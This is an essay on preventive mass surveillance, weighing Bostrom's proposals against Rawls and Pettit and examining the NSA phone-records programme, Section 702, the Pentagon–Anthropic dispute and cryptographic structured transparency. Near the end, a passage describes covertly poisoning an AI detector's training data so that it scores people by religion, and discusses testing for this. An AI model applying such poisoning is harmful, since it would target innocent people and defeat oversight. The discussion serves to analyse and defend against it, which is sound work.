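Bostrom has two replies to the turnkey objection that would hold even if no design could make the system safe from capture. One is that building a risky system doesn't necessarily increase the total risk of totalitarianism. A well-intentioned government that builds one during a calm period may prevent a less scrupulous government from building a worse one in a crisis. The other is that some additional risk might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against Type-1 threats.

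The pre-emption claim depends on three assumptions: that a crash programme is reasonably likely if nobody builds a reserve, that it would be much more prone to abuse than a system designed without time pressure, and that the reserve would take its place. The first two are plausible, because people who fear imminent death will demand action and give little thought to rights of appeal.

The third is doubtful. In Snowden's scenario, the crisis comes after the state has built the system, and a new leader uses it as an excuse to remove the safeguards. A frightened legislature would start with the reserve system it already had and might well expand it. Even a system that keeps its safeguards can do harm. Bostrom notes that it might inspire other surveillance systems without the same democratic protections, and that design flaws may become apparent only after a period of normal operation.

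A government could also gain much of the benefit without installing any cameras. It could draft the emergency law in advance, with an expiry date and a role for the courts, and it could fund and publish a surveillance design that independent engineers have tried to break. A later crash programme could then build on this work. The preparation would help if the warning lasted months but not if it lasted only hours, so the case for installing cameras in advance rests on the shortest warnings.

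Bostrom's argument for accepting some risk is harder to assess because it depends on how bad each outcome is. He sets the threshold for devastation low enough to include events from which civilization could recover. A world tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, because it would permanently blight humanity's potential. So by his own standards, a small chance of lasting world tyranny could outweigh a larger chance of a disaster near the threshold. A brief tyranny in one country would be far less serious than either.

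### Two risks over fifty years

To illustrate the dependence on these judgements with invented figures, suppose that each year brings a 0.2 per cent chance of a vulnerability that is fatal to civilization unless someone stops it. Over 50 years the chance of devastation is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5 per cent. If a reserve stops half of these disasters, the yearly chance falls to 0.1 per cent and the 50-year chance to 4.9 per cent.

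The reserve also creates a risk of tyranny. If there is a 0.2 per cent chance each year that someone captures it and uses it to rule, the chance over the period is 9.5 per cent. Doing without a reserve carries that risk too. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a frightened government starts a crash programme at some point, and a 60 per cent chance that such a programme ends in tyranny, the combined chance is 12 per cent.

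On these figures, the reserve lowers the chances of both devastation and tyranny, so Bostrom is right about both. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Devastation, no reserve | Devastation, reserve | Tyranny, no reserve | Tyranny, reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5% | 4.9% | 12% | 9.5% |
| Yearly chance of capture is 0.4% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 12% | 18.2% |
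| Crash programme has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of ending in tyranny | 9.5% | 4.9% | 3% | 9.5% |
| Reserve stops only a tenth of disasters, and a panic adds a 20% chance of capture | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12% | 13.1% |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, one can roughly add their chances. The reserve is then well ahead, with a total of about 14 per cent against 22 for the crash programme. Doubling the yearly chance of capture puts the reserve slightly behind, at 23 against 22. Halving both figures for the crash programme also puts the reserve behind, at 14 against 13. The last row keeps the 20 per cent chance of a panic and combines two doubts about the reserve, that it will miss attacks which come without a public warning and that a crisis is the easiest time to seize it. Together, these doubts leave the reserve marginally worse than the crash programme.

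The totals also change if one outcome is worse than the other. With a yearly capture rate of 0.3 per cent, the reserve raises the chance of tyranny from about 12 per cent to about 14 per cent and still roughly halves the chance of devastation. The reserve is then the better choice unless tyranny is more than about 2.4 times as bad as devastation, which someone who expects the tyranny to be permanent may well believe.

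A yearly capture rate of 0.2 per cent means that about one five-year government in a hundred would turn the system against the public, and a rate of 0.4 per cent means about one in fifty. Whether to build the system can depend on this difference, but no political scientist could say which figure is closer for a given country, let alone for its governments forty years from now. Experience would not settle the question either, because a country would need about 1,500 years without a capture before it could be 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate was no higher than 0.2 per cent.

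The model also overrates the reserve by leaving out any attacks the crash programme might prevent, although prevention would be that programme's whole purpose. But it may underrate the reserve by omitting tyrannies that might arise after a devastating attack, when survivors could turn to anyone who promised order.

### What the priority of liberty makes of the comparison

The priority of liberty allows the risk of devastation to be weighed against the risk of tyranny, because both would destroy basic liberties, but it excludes benefits of other kinds. Rawls would therefore leave out the other benefits of effective policing, which Bostrom suggests in passing might also make a risk of totalitarianism worth accepting.

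The model discounts evils by their improbability, as Rawls disliked in Learned Hand's rule, but it applies the discount to a different kind of decision. A judge uses Hand's rule to decide when the state may override a liberty that somebody is exercising now. A reserve that is truly off has not yet overridden anything, so the decision to build it is closer to the design of an institution. Judgements of likelihood have a proper place in such design. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls has the framers of a constitution choose, among just and feasible arrangements, the one most likely to lead to a just and effective legal order.

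But framers need probabilities that they can defend to their fellow citizens, and nobody has any for the capture of a reserve or the discovery of a black ball. For some choices made in that kind of ignorance, Rawls recommends the maximin rule, which is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't help here because both options have the same worst outcome, whether a person fears devastation or tyranny more. A country with a reserve could still suffer devastation, and a crash programme could still grow into a tyranny in a country without one.

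For Rawls, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit a liberty. A defender of a reserve system could say that it limits nothing while it is off. This would be more convincing if people could check that it was off. If they can't, some will behave as though the cameras were running, and the effects on speech and association will begin before any emergency. The defender would then have to show that a considerably less restrictive measure, such as the emergency law and the published design, would not do nearly as well.

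Turning the system on is a separate decision from building it, and would have to meet Rawls's demanding test of a constitutional crisis. A court or legislature needs time to decide whether a crisis is real, but the system is kept in reserve because there may be only hours to act. A shorter warning time therefore strengthens the case for having the system ready but weakens control over whoever activates it. A constitution could let the executive act alone for three days, after which the system would shut down unless the legislature voted to continue. That would be a sensible rule, but during those three days the executive could surveil legislators as they decided how to vote.

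### A power that nobody uses

All of this assumes that a reserve harms liberty only if someone uses it or people fear that someone is using it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit rejects this assumption. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. Pettit's example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes for years, but only because the master lets him, and he has reason to keep the master in a good mood.

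The historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to electronic surveillance in *Liberty, Liberalism and Surveillance*, a 2013 interview. He argued that people lose liberty as soon as someone has the power to read their e-mails at will, whether or not anyone reads them. On this view, citizens become less free on the day the cameras go up, because from then on they depend on the goodwill of whoever can turn the system on. The yearly chance of capture is therefore the wrong measure of the harm done by a reserve system.

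Defenders of a more traditional view, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. On this view, a gentle giant who could imprison everyone in a village but almost certainly never will takes away very little of their freedom. If they are right, the republican objection adds nothing to the fifty-year model, which already counts the chance of abuse. Pettit would answer that the villagers still live at the giant's mercy, however gentle he is, and that this is a bad way to live. Evidence about surveillance will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what freedom is.

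However, a republican does not have to oppose every reserve. Pettit objects to arbitrary power, which the people subject to it cannot control, but he accepts that a state may tax and police its citizens if they can hold it to their common interests. He also worries about private domination. In a world of easy nukes, anyone with a battery and a piece of glass has his neighbours at his mercy, and an extortionist could exploit this. A state that does nothing about it leaves its citizens dominated too. So the republican also has to compare two dangers, domination by the state and domination by other citizens, and the result depends on how much control citizens would have over the reserve.

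Civilian control over an army depends partly on people being able to see what it does, such as when tanks leave the barracks, and partly on the thousands of soldiers who would have to agree to a coup. Misusing a reserve surveillance system run largely by software would require far fewer accomplices, and people would have no way of telling that a camera in their home had started to record.

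## American bulk collection of phone records

Between October 2001 and June 2013, Americans could not know for certain that the NSA was collecting records of their phone calls. This was preventive surveillance, intended to find terrorists before they attacked, in a country with elections, independent courts and a free press. The programme provides evidence on whether mass collection stops attacks, whether officials abuse it, and whether a democracy can end it.

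### An emergency that lasted for years

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect phone and internet metadata in bulk, without court orders. Phone metadata is roughly what appears on an itemized bill: the numbers on each call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said.

The fullest official account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board, an independent bipartisan agency, reports that Bush based his order on a finding that the attacks had created an extraordinary emergency. He renewed the order every thirty to sixty days until 2007, finding each time that the emergency continued. Government inspectors later wrote that the programme had become "a permanent surveillance tool". Expiry dates, a common limit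 on emergency powers, achieved little here because the president who wanted the programme also decided whether to renew it.

In December 2005, The New York Times revealed that the NSA was also intercepting the contents of some international calls and emails. Phone companies became uneasy about handing over their records, and reporters at USA Today were already investigating that part of the programme. The government therefore asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which sits in secret, to order the companies to cooperate. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorized investigation.

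The government's lawyers conceded that many of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant because analysts could find hidden connections only by searching the whole collection. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request on 24 May 2006 in a ten-page order that gave no legal reasoning. Congress had renewed Section 215 two months earlier, after a public debate in which officials did not disclose how they planned to use it. No FISA court judge explained the legal basis for the programme in an opinion until August 2013.

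The oversight board called the lawyers' argument circular. Under that argument, if the government invents a way to search everything, everything becomes relevant, including bank records, hotel bookings and library loans. The lawyers' argument does describe a real problem that also applies to the Panopticon. But Congress had required relevance to limit what the FBI could collect, and officials removed that limit without telling voters.

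Secrecy also delayed correction. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a huge database of calls, but officials did not confirm it and the collection went on. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed his answer was false.

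### From one number to 420,000

NSA analysts were supposed to start each search of the records from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a listed terrorist group. If an American used the number, lawful political or religious activity could not be the only ground for suspicion, but officials could consider joining a rally or attending a particular place of worship alongside other grounds.

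The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. In the oversight board's example, each number has 75 new contacts, so the second of these three "hops" reaches 5,625 numbers and the third reaches more than 420,000.

In 2012 the FISA court approved automatic searches that copied the results for all approved seeds into a separate store. The board calculated that with about 300 seeds a year, this store would contain records involving over 120 million phone numbers. The calculation assumes that different suspects' contacts hardly overlap, so the true figure may have been much lower. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they did not suspect their target of terrorism, and the court's orders did not require a record of those searches.

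### Twelve claimed successes

After the leaks, intelligence officials compiled a list of 54 events in which phone records or a separate programme, Section 702, had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined all 12 and sorted them by how the records had helped, placing some in more than one category.

| How the phone records helped | Cases | The board's assessment |
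|---|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 | Helped investigators focus their resources elsewhere |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 | Nearly always repeated what the FBI had found by other means |
| Helped rank leads in urgent investigations | 4 | Did not help to disrupt an attack |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 | He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway |
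| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 | |
| Contributed directly to disrupting a plot | 0 | |

The one newly identified suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted by a jury in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Officials also cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. Investigators had found Zazi through his emails to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. The phone records then gave them a new number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

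The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A review group appointed by President Obama had similarly concluded in December 2013 that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could readily have obtained the information with conventional orders.

Bulk collection had practical advantages. The NSA could search at once, while a request to a phone company might take days or longer. It kept records for five years, while companies had to keep them for only 18 months. Analysts could also see the contacts of a suspect's contacts, which might reveal that two known suspects shared an acquaintance. But the evidence the board saw did not show that these advantages had produced any concrete result that other methods could not have. Under Rawls's test for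 regulating a liberty, that is a strong reason to reject the programme, because a considerably less restrictive method was available and seems to have worked about as well.

Defenders of the programme often cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who had phoned a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen while living in San Diego. They argued that bulk records would have revealed that he was in the United States. The board blamed the failure to find him mainly on agencies that did not share what they knew about him. The NSA was already monitoring the safe house, so it did not need everyone else's phone records to trace a call to it.

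Two of the board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme. One, Rachel Brand, argued that the value of a preventive programme can't depend only on whether it has already stopped an attack. She has a point, because seven years is a short trial. If the programme disrupted plots at a constant average rate, seven years without a success would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 0.43 a year, or about one plot every 2.3 years. But officials could make the same argument for any surveillance that had not worked yet. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine 2014), the board chairman's testimony to Congress, cites the 9/11 Commission's principle that the executive must show that a power materially improves security. Rawls also puts the burden of proof on the government.

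Bostrom can reply that ordinary terrorism is far less deadly than the catastrophes he has in mind. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and his threshold for devastation is about 400,000 times as high. A programme too intrusive to justify as a defence against ordinary terrorism might be justified if the threat were a germ that could kill billions.

This answers the complaint that the programme took away too much liberty for what was at stake, but it does not make the method better at finding plotters. Analysts started from people they already suspected, so they would have missed a lone microbiologist who had never phoned anyone close to a known terrorist. The programme's poor record also does not show that the Panopticon would fail, since cameras would record the microbiologist's work. The record is a better guide to how far anyone should trust officials who call a secret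 programme necessary. For years they told the FISA court that this one was vital to national security, but the evidence they eventually had to produce was weak.

### Broken rules

The limits on searching were a condition of the FISA court's approval, but the NSA broke them every day for more than two years. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned that the agency was automatically comparing incoming phone records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had the required approval. The NSA said it had thought the rules applied only to records it had already "archived", an interpretation that Judge Reggie Walton said "strains credulity".

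An internal review then found a second automated tool that searched the records without approval. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had also broken the rules by searching the phone records manually, without realizing which database they were using. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software, but two analysts later searched for 280 foreign numbers that nobody had approved. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

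In March 2009, Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply. For the next six months, the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search. But Walton let the collection continue, partly because the government kept telling him it was vital. A judge who sits in secret and hears only one side has little basis for doubting such a claim.

The violations after 2009 were smaller. The NSA found nearly 3,000 files of call records that it should have deleted after five years, and it accidentally received a large number of customers' credit card numbers from a phone company.

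Critics most fear deliberate abuse, but Medine told Congress that the board had seen no evidence of bad faith and that the violations resulted from the programme's complexity and vast scope. NSA employees have, however, deliberately misused other surveillance powers. In September 2013 the agency's inspector general reported 12 substantiated cases since 2003, several involving employees who had spied on current or former partners. That is a small number for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but it includes only those who were caught.

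The record therefore supports Benjamin Wittes's trust in the agency's motives more than his trust in its compliance systems. To their credit, government lawyers reported the violations to the court themselves. But they could report only what they had noticed, and for more than two years they missed a daily breach of the programme's most important rule. A Panopticon would have far more software and staff to supervise. The absence of deliberate abuse also does little to answer the turnkey objection.

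### Two closures

The first rulings from ordinary courts conflicted. In December 2013, Judge Richard Leon in Washington held that the programme was probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later Judge William Pauley in New York upheld it. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the programme and that the programme conflicted with a law restricting when phone companies may share customers' records. In May 2015, a federal appeals court agreed that Section 215 did not authorize the programme and overturned Pauley's decision. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June, and the NSA stopped bulk collection of phone records at the end of November.

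Under the new law, the companies kept the records. If the FISA court approved the search term, the NSA could obtain records of a suspect's calls and those of the suspect's contacts, two hops instead of three. The new system was narrower but still produced a great deal of data. In 2017 the agency had 40 targets and received about 534 million records, including duplicates. In 2018 it announced that companies had been sending records it had no right to receive, and that it was deleting everything it had collected under the new system since 2015. It shut the system down early in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The oversight board reported that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information that the bureau did not already have.

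A democracy can dismantle mass surveillance systems. The United States closed one such programme and then closed its replacement. The NSA had also ended its bulk collection of internet metadata before Snowden's leaks, after deciding that it was of limited value. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that in November 2026, voters in cities across the country chose to get rid of Flock cameras, which monitor roads, or to require public approval before installing them.

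A weaker version of the claim still holds. Bulk collection lasted 14 years and ended only after a contractor broke the law to reveal it. Nobody had used the records to stop opponents from organizing, so activists, judges and legislators were free to work against the programme. The government also gave up few benefits by ending it, because it had achieved so little. A government would find it far harder to end a system that its officials believed had saved a city.

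### A programme that officials value

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder test of whether a democracy can give up surveillance. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Intelligence agencies use Section 702 to collect the electronic communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year. A court approves the programme annually, but the agencies need no warrant for each target. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and can search the database for a particular American without a warrant.

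The agencies have misused those searches. A FISA court opinion declassified in 2023 describes a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. FBI Director Kash Patel now says that over 99 per cent of the bureau's searches comply with the rules, but that rate can't include searches that nobody logged. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports that an unpublished FISA court ruling criticized the government for using filter tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. As with the alert list in 2009, the problem seems to have been a tool that worked outside the rules for ordinary searches.

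Section 702 expired in June 2026 after members of both parties blocked a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The House had voted 235–191 to renew it until 2029, but the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Collection continues because the law allows it until the court's existing orders expire on 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

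As of late November 2026, the Trump administration and some senior Democrats want Congress to renew the law before a Democratic majority takes over in January and adds stronger warrant requirements. Congress has let a valued surveillance law expire, but it has not yet shown that it will let the surveillance stop.

### Bought data and the dispute over Claude

Agencies can obtain much of the same kind of information without either programme. The government can legally buy people's personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, as Mother Jones reports. In a letter that Senator Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought some records of Americans' internet traffic. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter in which a coalition of advocacy groups argues that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse such data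 and so to reveal people's habits, associations and beliefs. If so, AI is removing another limit that staff time used to place on surveillance.

The use of AI to analyse citizens' data became a public dispute in February 2026, when contract talks between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic broke down. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon insisted on being able to put technology it had bought to any lawful use. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut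 commercial ties with it.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorized national security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Neither case was about surveillance that the Pentagon had carried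 out.

"Any lawful purpose", the term the Pentagon demanded, is a weak limit while the law lets agencies buy personal data without a warrant. In a comment in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, EFF supports Judge Lin's ruling but objects that Congress has left Americans' privacy to private negotiations between the military and an AI company. A follower of Rawls would have the same objection, because Rawls wants citizens to guarantee one another's liberties publicly. A clause in a supplier's contract can't do that, since the government can look for another supplier.

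## Surveillance limited by cryptography and shared permission

A limit built into the surveillance system would be harder to avoid than one in a supplier's contract, because officials who wanted to exceed it would have to break the cryptography or persuade other people who hold part of the key. To reduce the danger of turnkey totalitarianism, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to permit the system to operate and giving each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

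This approach is called structured transparency, and the idea is much older than computers. A secret ballot lets officials count votes without learning how anyone voted. A guard with a bomb-sniffing dog can check a suitcase for explosives without seeing what else is in it.

### Who may know what

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the idea. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who may know what and when, and what they may do with it.

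They say such rules are hard to enforce because of three problems. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. The bundling problem is that a fact often comes attached to other facts, as when a doorman checks a customer's age on a driving licence and also reads her address. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records was a national-scale example of bundling. The recursive oversight problem is that an overseer who checks how others handle the data usually has to see the data too, so somebody must then watch the overseer.

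Trask and colleagues divide a solution into five components.

| Component | What it guarantees | Physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who process the information can't read it | A sealed envelope |
| Output privacy | People who receive the result can't work back from it to other private facts | A letter that leaves out sensitive details |
| Input verification | The information comes from a source the recipient trusts | A signature |
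| Output verification | Nobody tampered with the information or processed it wrongly | A wax seal |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules without the agreement of those entitled to a say | A deposit box that needs several keys |

Without computers, privacy and verification tend to conflict. A tax auditor, for example, can't check a company's accounts without reading them. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can largely remove this conflict, because an auditor could run a test on encrypted accounts and learn only the result.

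### Calculating with records nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer, so the computer's owner can read neither the data nor the answer. But it doesn't guarantee that the owner ran the right calculation.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something together without showing one another their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of a disease they have in total. A hospital with 50 cases splits that figure into three random-looking parts, such as 17, −40 and 73, keeps one and gives one to each of the other hospitals. The other hospitals do the same. Each then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. The method protects each hospital's figure unless the other two combine what they know.

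A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The customer could prove to the doorman that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth. But the proof would be just as valid if the licensing office had recorded the wrong date.

Threshold keys divide the power to decrypt among several holders. *VeilAudit* (2025), a proposal for auditing cryptocurrency transactions, keeps each user's identity encrypted until a set number of authorities agree to reveal it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised the usual method. To require three holders out of five, the designer draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key, and gives each holder one point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but a parabola through only two of them could cross the axis at any height, so two holders together learn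 nothing about the key.

Trask and colleagues also discuss differential privacy, which typically adds random noise to statistics so that the published result hardly depends on any one person's data. It suits a health agency that wants to count infections, but it can't protect a plotter from a system whose purpose is to name him, because that result has to depend on his data. A preventive system can protect output privacy only by revealing as little as possible about everyone else.

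### Three keys out of five

Suppose a country of 50 million people combines these methods. Sellers of chemicals and laboratory equipment must report every purchase in encrypted form. A detector gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their purchases resemble preparations for a biological attack. Officials may learn a customer's name only if the score is above 90. A court, a parliamentary committee, the data protection authority, the police and a civil liberties organization each hold a key, and any three of them together can unlock a name.

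The sellers encrypt their records and sign them so that nobody else can plant a false purchase. A computing centre runs the detector on the encrypted records and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used the approved version. The five bodies check the proof, and three of them unlock one fact about each customer, whether the score is above 90. If it is, they unlock that customer's suspicious purchases under a case number. They unlock the customer's name only if three bodies find the case convincing.

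| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Each seller | Its own customers' purchases, as before |
| Computing centre | Encrypted records and encrypted scores |
| Each of the five bodies | Case numbers and suspicious purchases for scores above 90 |
| Police investigators | Names in cases that three bodies have approved |
| Public | The number of cases and approvals, if the law requires officials to publish it |

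*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) divides the work similarly for a different purpose. It describes a system in which people sign a statement that becomes public only if enough others sign. A registrar checks who is eligible, a collection service counts encrypted submissions, an auditor settles disputes, and several trustees share the power to decrypt. The organizer must fix the rules, including what happens if too few people sign, before recruiting anyone. Dissidents could use such a system to find out whether they have allies, so cryptography can also help the people a surveillance state would most want to isolate.

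If the five bodies see only a score, they can check whether officials followed the procedure but not whether the suspicion is reasonable. But if they see the purchases, a rare instrument may be enough to identify the laboratory that bought it.

The people who approve cases would also have roughly 14 to review each day, enough for approval to become a habit. In a population of 50 million with one plotter per million people, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent a year would flag about 5,000 innocent people and at most 50 plotters annually. Encryption hides the innocent people's names until someone approves their cases, but it doesn't help the detector tell them apart from plotters.

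Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed the name structured transparency, recommends in *Security without Dystopia* that such systems allow investigators only a limited "query budget". This would make mass surveillance impossible even for officials who had permission to search. But if the bodies could open only 1,000 of the 5,050 cases and had no good way to rank them, they would find about 10 of the 50 plotters. That might be worthwhile against ordinary terrorism, but if the plotters had a germ that needed only one release, about 40 of them would still be free to try.

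### If three bodies collude

In this example, the same divided key protects the sellers' records, the scores and the names. Three bodies with copies of the encrypted records could therefore read any customer's purchases, whatever the score. The limit of 90 holds only as long as at least three of the five refuse to decrypt anything else. Honest bodies can use the zero-knowledge proof to check what they are unlocking, but it can't stop dishonest ones from decrypting other data. The official log would not record decryption done on their own computers.

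*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), which proposes another design for cryptocurrency transactions, acknowledges this limit. The design's mathematics guarantees only that decryption requires enough key holders. "Legal authorization is not a cryptographic condition", so institutions have to enforce it through their own procedures and a log of every decryption.

Dividing the key still helps a great deal if the bodies are independent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to collude, the chance that at least three of the five are willing is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single key holder. The calculation fails if one faction can take over all five. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a government gains control of every appointment, the total risk rises to about 5.8 per cent, most of it from those appointments. For a constitutional designer, who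 makes the appointments therefore matters more than slightly stronger encryption.

Requiring all five keys would put the chance of ordinary collusion at 1 in 100,000, but it would also make the system fragile. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, an unlocking that needed all five would fail 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for one that needed three. A 41 per cent failure rate would be hard to accept for someone who expects only hours of warning, as in Bostrom's example of the blog post.

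*Seldom* (2024) proposes an anonymity network whose users the authorities can identify in exceptional cases. Under its requirements, police must be able to get data quickly when danger is imminent, but whoever decides on a request must be able to refuse it, for example when the target is a whistleblower or a journalist critical of the government. *Seldom* also calls for the public to know about targeted surveillance, while acknowledging that timely disclosure would help criminals evade it. A threshold key determines how many people must agree on a decision, but it can't resolve any of these conflicts.

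### If someone changes the target

A government could also misuse the system without breaking any of its protections. It could replace the detector with one that gives high scores to people who buy printing equipment and loudspeakers. If three bodies approved the new version, the sellers would then sign their records, the centre would run its calculation, and the zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that the centre had used the approved detector. Trask and colleagues accept that such tools are "morally agnostic" and that a malevolent actor could protect people's data perfectly while using the results to manipulate them.

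Members of the five bodies would probably notice if the suspicious purchases were suddenly all loudspeakers. A subtler change would be harder to spot, especially if the detector is an AI model retrained every month. A few altered training examples might raise the scores of customers who also buy from religious bookshops, and nobody could find this by reading the model's millions of numbers. Auditors could look for it by testing the detector on invented customers who differ only in their religion. If the government published the detector, anyone could run such tests, but plotters could then learn how to keep their scores below 90.

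Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to compare photos that people uploaded to its cloud service with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Encryption would have prevented Apple from examining any match until an account had about 30 of them. Apple also said it would use only images listed by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. Critics replied that a government could order the company to add political images, and Apple promised to refuse. The encryption could have enforced the threshold, but only Apple's promise would have kept a government from adding to the list. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

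### What works today, and how fast

Organizations have used some of these methods for years. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction that used secure multi-party computation to keep their bids secret. The calculation took about half an hour.

SecureDNA, a system that has run since late 2022, is much closer to preventive surveillance. It lets manufacturers of synthetic DNA check their orders against a database of hazards while keeping both the orders and the database secret. It works in near real time, partly because the software only has to check whether a sequence is on a list and doesn't have to interpret anyone's behaviour.

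In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in the design surrounding the system's cryptography, even though cryptographers had proved the underlying mathematics secure. A later version of the software fixed the main weakness. SecureDNA divides an important key among several servers, but power is still concentrated in the foundation that runs the system. Sherman and colleagues call the foundation the "singular root of trust" because it creates that key and issues the certificates on which the other parties rely.

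Such a system also protects only against orders that pass through it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. They attribute the gaps in poorer countries largely to governments that have not yet dealt with the subject, and less to active opposition. That is fairly encouraging, since a government with no policy is easier to persuade than one that has rejected the idea.

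More complicated detectors are much slower. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while secure multi-party computation needs less computation but many more messages between the parties. Encrypted calculations can still take thousands of times as long as ordinary ones. Suppose the purchase detector needs a thousandth of a second per customer on readable data, and encryption makes it 10,000 times slower. One processor would then take 16 years instead of 14 hours to check all 50 million customers, and 1,000 processors would take about six days. A weekly check looks feasible, but checking within hours would need a far larger computing centre.

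The same slowdown would make the Panopticon unaffordable. If analysing each person's video accounted for $10 of the $140 a year that Bostrom supposes, analysing it in encrypted form would raise that $10 to $100,000. A state that wanted to watch everyone through cameras would therefore have to process unencrypted video and trust whoever guarded the computers.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

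Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be designed to enhance liberty. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as people have now, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

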